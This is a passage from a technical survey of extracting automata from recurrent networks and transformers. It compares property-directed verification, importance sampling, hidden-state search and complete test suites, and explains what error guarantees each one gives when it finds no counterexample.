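In the later experiments, Mayr and colleagues deliberately added violations to a training set of 100,000 sequences. The added sequences broke the empty-cart rule or contained two purchases in a row. They then trained the network until it made no mistakes on 16,000 test sequences. They wanted to know whether the network had learned the bad behaviour and whether the direct check would detect it.

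| | Empty cart | Two purchases in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first violation | 0.7 to 3.9 s | 37 to 81 s |
| Average time for the whole run | 103 to 191 s | 148 to 428 s |

The ranges cover three values of ε. Extracting an automaton for the network itself took only 8 to 36 seconds on average, much less time than producing a full description of the violations. The full description was more specific, though. One automaton showed that the network accepts a purchase with an empty cart right after the customer opens a session and lists the products. Listing the products in an open session seemed to be enough to make the network accept a purchase.

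Mayr and colleagues report that the check correctly found that both rules were broken. However, one run for the second rule at ε = 0.01 took only 0.002 seconds, about as long as the cruise controller runs that returned empty results. That run probably missed the planted violations.

These experiments do not show that the direct check would have found the 2019 violation. They used a different network, in which the researchers had planted violations that random strings could reach fairly easily. Mayr and colleagues also did not check the automata extracted from the second network against the two rules, so it is unclear whether extraction would have missed the planted violations.

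### Property-directed verification

The method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, property-directed verification, learns the network's own language but checks every hypothesis against the rule. It is based on black-box checking, which *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes as a cycle of learning a model, searching it for violations, and trying these on the real system. For networks, the cycle has four steps:

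1. L* builds a hypothesis for the network's language.
2. Verification software looks for a forbidden string that the hypothesis accepts.
3. If it finds one, the procedure runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string, the procedure stops with a proven violation. Otherwise the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L* returns to step 1.
4. If there is no such string, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such string is a counterexample for L*. If the whole sample contains none, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the rule.

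In the example with 20 a's in a row, this method finds the violation in its first cycle because the violation follows from a simple pattern in what the network accepts. If the network accepts only one long secret string, which the rule forbids, the first hypothesis rejects everything and step 2 finds nothing. The result then depends entirely on the random test in step 4.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove that if violations have a total probability above ε, the procedure reports "satisfied" with probability at most δ, the chosen failure probability. Their proof considers a single random test, although a run may include several. The theorem still holds, and the user doesn't have to divide δ among the tests as Angluin did. Step 4 begins only when the hypothesis accepts nothing forbidden, so any violation in the sample is also a counterexample. Once L* has added it to the table, every later hypothesis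 accepts it, and the procedure can no longer report "satisfied". A wrong report therefore requires every random string in the run, including at least one complete test, to miss the violations, so the guarantee is the same as for a single random test. The search in step 2 can find further violations, but it does not lower ε.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the method with random testing and with extraction followed by a check. They trained 30 networks on randomly generated DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and derived 138 rules by turning some rejecting states of these DFAs into accepting ones. They set ε = δ = 0.0005 and limited each run to ten minutes.

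| Method | Rules with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violations | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then a check | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification did much better than extraction followed by a check, and its final automata averaged 26 states instead of 319. It found shorter violations than random testing did, with a tenth of the queries, but for at least 13 rules it missed violations that random testing found. The rarity problem therefore still affected it in this experiment.

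Random testing was slower partly because of how the tester set its sample size. It used a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of strings needed to estimate the probability of a violation to within ε. At these settings that number is 16.6 million, so most of the 16 random tests that found no violations must have run until the time limit. If all of them did, they account for about three quarters of the total time for random testing. About 15,200 strings without a violation are enough to show that the probability is at most ε. A tester that stopped there would have been much faster, but might also have found fewer violations.

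Khmelnitsky and colleagues also ran the three methods on their seven contact-sequence networks. The rule forbade any step between two people who had never met, regardless of when other meetings took place. All three methods found violations in every network. Random testing and property-directed verification were about equally fast, averaging 0.48 and 0.41 seconds, while extraction took almost 11 minutes. But the violations found by random testing averaged 13 people in length, compared with two for the other methods, and a two-person sequence shows exactly which contact the network wrongly accepts.

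A violation can also lead to others that random sampling would hardly ever reach. In one network, the method found that abcee was a violation and that abce formed a loop in the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 resulting strings, the longest with 401 symbols. They then automated this by repeating loops along each violation and running the network on the 100 longer strings from each loop to confirm which were violations too. For 81 of the 109 violations, they found a loop that produced more than 20 violations.

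The choice of sampler in step 4 made a large difference. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) compared three samplers with a five-minute limit. Sampling plain random strings revealed violations of 94 rules, sampling strings generated from the hypothesis revealed violations of 109, and a search guided by the network's output value revealed violations of only 30. However, if the sampler depends on the hypothesis, the distribution changes during the run, and the guarantee for a fixed D no longer applies.

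### Explanations for part of the input space

A user may also want to know how the network behaves on certain strings without having a rule to check. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) presents LEXR, a method that describes the strings the network accepts within a region chosen by the user. Both the region and the description are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for sequences with operators such as "eventually" and "always". If a network accepts only strings made entirely of a's or entirely of b's, and the user asks about strings that contain an a, the description should be "always a".

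LEXR looks for the smallest formula that fits all counterexamples so far, without using an observation table, and submits it to Angluin's random test. On a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, with ε = δ = 0.05, it gave formulas that were 100% accurate for nine of twelve regions. It ran out of time on the other three, with an average accuracy of 54%. Its formulas had at most eight parts, whereas the DFAs that Ghosh and Neider extracted for comparison averaged 44 states or more.

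LEXR also exposed an error in a network trained to accept strings in which every a is immediately followed by b. The network had scored 100% on its test set, but LEXR did not return the expected formula. LEXR's random test had found a 34-symbol string that the network accepts even though one a is followed by c.

Ghosh and Neider's guarantee bounds the error over all strings, even when the question is restricted to a region. Outside the region, the correct answer is always "not accepted". Suppose D draws strings of ten symbols uniformly over {a, b, c}, and the user asks about strings made only of a's. Only one string in 59,049 is in this region, so the answer "the network accepts nothing here" meets the guarantee at ε = 0.05 even if it is wrong. As with the correctly shaped trees in the bracket experiment, the error within a region of probability s can be as high as ε/s.

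Khmelnitsky and colleagues' definition of robustness has the same weakness. A network is robust around a string if small changes to the string do not alter its classification. Their definition requires the misclassified neighbours to have a probability below ε among all strings. For a string of 50 symbols over {a, b}, the strings that differ from it in at most five places make up only about 2 in a billion strings of that length, so with ε = 0.01 every network would count as robust around it. In their random-testing experiments, however, they generated neighbours by altering the original string, so ε limits how often the network misclassifies a randomly altered version.

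## Finding more disagreements with the same number of queries

Like those robustness tests, an equivalence test can focus its queries on strings where a disagreement seems likely. It often finds more counterexamples this way, but this changes what the user can conclude when it finds none.

### Changing the sampler

The simplest change is to set a quota for each length. Suppose the tester draws m strings of each of L lengths, and the automaton is wrong about a fraction pⱼ of the strings of the j-th length. All the strings miss the disagreement set with probability

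(1 − p₁)ᵐ · (1 − p₂)ᵐ · … · (1 − p_L)ᵐ.

This probability is at most (1 − p)^(mL), where p is the average of the fractions, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. A test with quotas is therefore at least as likely to find a disagreement as an ordinary test that uses the same number of strings and picks each string's length uniformly at random. Quotas also bound the error at each length. If 1,000 strings of each length from 1 to 24 produce no disagreement, then with 95% confidence the average error across lengths is at most 0.0125%. At the same confidence, the error is at most 0.62% at all 24 lengths at once.

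Quotas do not help much with nested brackets, which are rare at every length. The tester can instead mutate strings that the network accepts. Suppose the hypothesis handles brackets correctly up to depth two, and the tester inserts two random symbols from the 28-symbol alphabet at random places in (()). This produces ((())) about once in 1,300 attempts.

Another option is to use the hypothesis automaton to choose test strings. The sampler has to favour states that random strings seldom reach. A walk that picks every transition with equal probability would only produce ordinary random strings, because each state has exactly one transition per symbol. The sampler can instead pick a state at random, take a string that leads there, add two random symbols, and then add a random ending from a set chosen to distinguish the states. The depth-two hypothesis has four states, three for zero, one and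 two open brackets and one for strings that no continuation can repair. The endings λ, ) and )) distinguish them.

| Sampler | Chance that one draw reveals the missing third level |
|---|---|
| Random words of length 10 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Hypothesis state, two random symbols, random ending | 1 in 9,408 |
| (()) with two random insertions | 1 in 1,307 |

Mutation also keeps working at greater nesting depths. Reaching four levels by mutating ((())) takes about 1,400 attempts, whereas among random words of length 10, those with four levels are about 3,200 times rarer than those with three. But the tester has to start from the latest counterexample each time.

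Mutated strings stay close to the strings they came from, so testing them can miss errors elsewhere. This helps explain why the test set for the email network missed 25.net. The valid addresses that Weiss and colleagues generated had at least nine symbols, and 25.net has six, so it is at least three deletions away from any of those addresses.

If a mutation-based or automaton-guided test finds no disagreement, the error bound applies to the distribution of strings that its sampler produces. The sampler may change from one hypothesis to the next, as long as the tester fixes it before drawing each test's sample. Each test then has its usual share of δ, and with probability at most δ the run returns an automaton whose error exceeds ε under the distribution used in the last test. However, that distribution depends on the course of the run and may be very different from that of the inputs the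 user cares about.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also draws from a distribution that favours suspected disagreements, but it then corrects for the bias. Let D be the distribution of interest and Q the one the tester samples from. Each string x has a weight

w(x) = D(x) / Q(x).

After m draws from Q, the tester adds up the weights of the drawn strings on which A and N disagree and divides by m. The result is an unbiased estimate of the error under D, because a string that Q produces ten times as often as D does gets a tenth of the weight. This requires Q to give a positive probability to every string in the disagreement set that D can produce.

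Suppose D draws strings of 20 symbols uniformly over {a, b}, and the automaton is wrong about the 211 strings with at least 18 a's. Its error is 0.0201%. A tester who suspects strings with many a's uses a Q that makes each symbol an a with probability 0.9. About 68% of the draws are then counterexamples, and a typical sample of 100 strings might look like this:

| Number of a's | Strings in the sample | Weight of each |
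|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.00000784 |
| 19 | 27 | 0.0000706 |
| 18 | 29 | 0.000635 |
| 17 or fewer | 32 | not needed, since A and N agree |

The weights of the 68 counterexamples add up to 0.0204, which gives an estimated error of 0.0204%. Plain sampling would need about 265,000 strings for the same precision.

The method can badly underestimate the error if the suspicion misses some of the automaton's mistakes. If the automaton were also wrong about every string with at least 11 b's, its error under D would be above 41%. But Q produces such a string only about once in 1.4 million draws, so the estimate from 100 draws would almost always still be near 0.02%. The estimator is unbiased only because it gives these rare strings very large weights, about 246,000 for a string with 11 b's.

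An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence of a low disagreement rate unless the weights have a reasonable upper limit. The earlier rule for moving a guarantee to another distribution applies, with the largest weight as the factor c, which in this example is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A simple remedy is to draw each string from D or from Q with equal probability. No weight can then exceed 2, and a first test of 738 strings without a disagreement supports the same 1% bound under D as 369 strings drawn from D alone. This method needs at most twice as many strings as sampling from D alone and has a much better chance of finding the suspected errors.

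### Probabilities too small for ordinary sampling

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling as a way to estimate how often a language model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) on random inputs. They used models with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions (such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words), and 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. All targets had probabilities below 1 in 100,000, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

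Two of the four methods used importance sampling. The first used the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would make the target more likely and raised their probability, treating each position separately. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs with a high score for the target, so it could also use combinations of tokens. The other two methods did not look for inputs that produce the target. One fitted a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other split the model's final internal vectors into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

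Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than recombination, which did better than the fitted curve. The fitted curve was barely better than always guessing the best constant. Treating positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

These rankings involve a correction that would not be available in practice. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using known probabilities for other tokens, because many methods often returned exactly zero, where their score is undefined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) removes this step with a score that remains finite at zero. On the same benchmark, the importance sampling methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens,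 and recombination tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu proposed splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the vectors survive each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The splitting method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal vectors, so its estimates can be wrong if the fit is poor.

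In automaton extraction, L* needs counterexamples to improve its hypothesis. Importance sampling provides them with every positive estimate, whereas recombination and splitting give only a probability estimate. But recombination and splitting can work where no search would find a counterexample. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

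Both studies are limited to single output tokens and to inputs whose tokens are independent. Random strings of a fixed length have independent tokens, but neither study estimated how often a network disagrees with an automaton.

### Searching the network's hidden states

Directed search uses the available information, instead of random draws, to choose where to look for counterexamples. The search by Weiss and colleagues, which reached depth eight on the bracket networks, starts with all the network's state vectors in one group. Each group acts as a state in a second, rough automaton. The search explores this automaton and the L* hypothesis in parallel, shortest strings first.

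1. If the network and the hypothesis classify a string differently on the way, that string is a counterexample.
2. If two strings lead to the same group but to different states of the hypothesis, the two automata must disagree somewhere. The hypothesis is minimal, so some ending distinguishes its two states.
3. The search adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the hypothesis is wrong about either one, the search returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise the group was too coarse, and the search splits it and starts again.

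The search stops when the two automata match. Weiss and colleagues state that this does not guarantee the hypothesis matches the network, since the groups are only an approximation. The search ended with exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 experiments on random regular languages with a 30-second limit.

Other searches use the state vectors differently, such as the A* search in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, which always continues from the candidate that looks most promising. But access to the network's internal values does not ensure a better search. In Khmelnitsky and colleagues' 2022 comparison, the search guided by the network's output value found violations of far fewer rules than testing plain random strings did.

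A transformer has no state vector that it updates symbol by symbol, so these searches do not apply to it directly. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) instead group the vectors that a transformer computes just before its final output layer. They trained one-layer transformers to predict the target automaton's state after each symbol of a 32-symbol string, with three training runs for each of seven small regular languages. The search recovered the target automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in less than 0.3 seconds.

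The parity results show that failing to find a disagreement can be weak evidence that an automaton matches the network. In two of the three parity runs, the search stopped at the correct automaton for parity within a quarter of a second. But the transformers had not learned parity on long strings. Over the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols, the three extracted automata agreed with the transformers' predictions only 49.6% of the time on average. Testing a few random strings of that length would have revealed the disagreement.

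### Test suites built from the hypothesis

A tester can also search systematically without looking inside the network. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed for testing finite-state machines, builds a list of test strings from the hypothesis. Each test string joins a string that leads to one of the hypothesis's states, a middle part, and an ending from W, a set of strings chosen to distinguish the states. The list contains every such combination whose middle part is no longer than a chosen limit.

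*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that a suite with middle parts of at most one symbol is complete, meaning that any black box that passes it and has no more states than the hypothesis must be equivalent to the hypothesis on every input. To allow for k additional states, the tester uses middle parts of up to k + 1 symbols.

If the tester assumes that the network's language has at most two states, it tests the two-state hypothesis for (ab)* on only the five strings λ, a, b, aa and ab, and the hypothesis passes even though it is wrong. Allowing for a third state increases the suite to 11 strings, including bb and aab, which both refute the hypothesis.

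The suites are much smaller than the set of all short strings. For a hypothesis with ten states over {a, b} and a network language with at most ten states, the suite needs at most 270 tests, compared with the 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols. Allowing for two more states raises the limit to 1,350. Each additional state multiplies the suite's size by roughly the number of symbols, so with 28 symbols, allowing for two more states raises it from 2,610 to about 2 million. For the 40-bit password, which takes 41 additional states, the suite would need about 8.8 trillion strings.

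As with testing all short strings, the guarantee requires a limit on the number of states, and nobody can justify such a limit for a trained network. Testers therefore often run only a random selection of strings with this three-part structure, which can still reveal disagreements that other methods miss. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) used model-guided tests to find counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted.

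*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry in the TAYSIR 2023 competition. For network 6, they extracted an automaton with 18 states and an error of 0.0002% on the competition's hidden strings. A stronger set of tests then found many more counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. At an error of 0.0002%, a random test of 369 strings would have found a disagreement in about 0.07% of runs.

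In Garat and colleagues' entry, Angluin's test had accepted an automaton with at most ten states for the same network. If the network's answers are consistent, any exact DFA for its language needs at least 18 states, so the accepted automaton has at least eight too few. This does not contradict the guarantee, since the automaton also made almost no errors on the competition's strings. On network 2, an automaton with eight states classified all the competition's strings correctly, but Muškardin and colleagues found one with ten states by using stronger tests.

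### What each method establishes when it finds nothing

| Method | What it needs from the network | What follows if it finds no counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin's test | Its answers | A bound on the error under D |
| Quotas, mutation or automaton-guided sampling | Its answers | A bound under the sampler's own distribution |
| Importance sampling | Its answers, plus gradients in Wu and Hilton's versions | A bound under D that is up to c times weaker |
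| Hidden-state search | State vectors, or a transformer's final internal vectors | No bound on the error |
| Complete test suite | Its answers | An exact match, if the assumed number of states is high enough |

Methods that need only answers, such as the random tests on trees by da Silva and Yovine, work on transformers without any changes.

Directed search finds more disagreements but gives no probability when it finds none, because nobody knows how likely it was to miss an existing one. Wu and Hilton point out that any method for finding bad inputs can become an importance sampling method, as long as the tester can compute the weights. That requires knowing the probability that the method produces each string. A search that follows a fixed order has no such probabilities, so the tester cannot reweight its results into an estimate.

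### Searching first, then running a PAC test

A user can have both benefits by running a directed search on each hypothesis before the random test.

1. L* builds a hypothesis.
2. The directed search looks for a counterexample for as long as the user allows. If it finds one, L* returns to step 1.
3. If the search finds nothing, the user draws fresh random strings from D, with the sample size from Angluin's formula. If one of them is a counterexample, L* returns to step 1. Otherwise the procedure returns the hypothesis.

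The probability that the combined procedure returns an automaton with an error above ε under D is at most δ, the same guarantee as for Angluin's test alone. The search only affects which hypotheses reach step 3, and step 3 still tests each of them on a fresh random sample, so Angluin's proof applies unchanged. The strings from the search do not count towards this sample, and neither do the strings that L* chooses for its table.

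The number i counts only random tests, so hypotheses that the directed search refutes don't make later random tests larger. Suppose the directed search refutes the first nine hypotheses and the tenth survives. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the tenth hypothesis needs a random test of 369 strings instead of 993. A user who had set aside the 6,813 strings that ten full tests would need could choose ε = 0.00054 from the start and use them all in the first random test, which would make the bound almost 20 times stricter.

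The user can also resume the search after a hypothesis passes a random test. If the search finds a counterexample, L* continues, and the next random test is run on the next hypothesis for which the search finds no counterexample. The total failure probability remains at most δ because the sum already covers every random test, including those after a pass.

The order in which the tester runs the strings in a random sample does not affect the guarantee, so it can draw the whole sample and then run the strings from shortest to longest. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) does this when learning models of systems that behave partly at random. Counterexamples are then more likely to be short. This helps because Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it more general.

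The directed search can greatly improve the automaton, but it does not tighten the stated bound. Both automata extracted from the GRU trained on brackets would almost certainly pass a test at ε = 0.01 on random words of length 10, so they would come with the same guarantee, even though the one from the directed search agrees with the network on far more of the training strings. The guarantee would reflect this difference only if the user drew the final test from strings like those in the training set.
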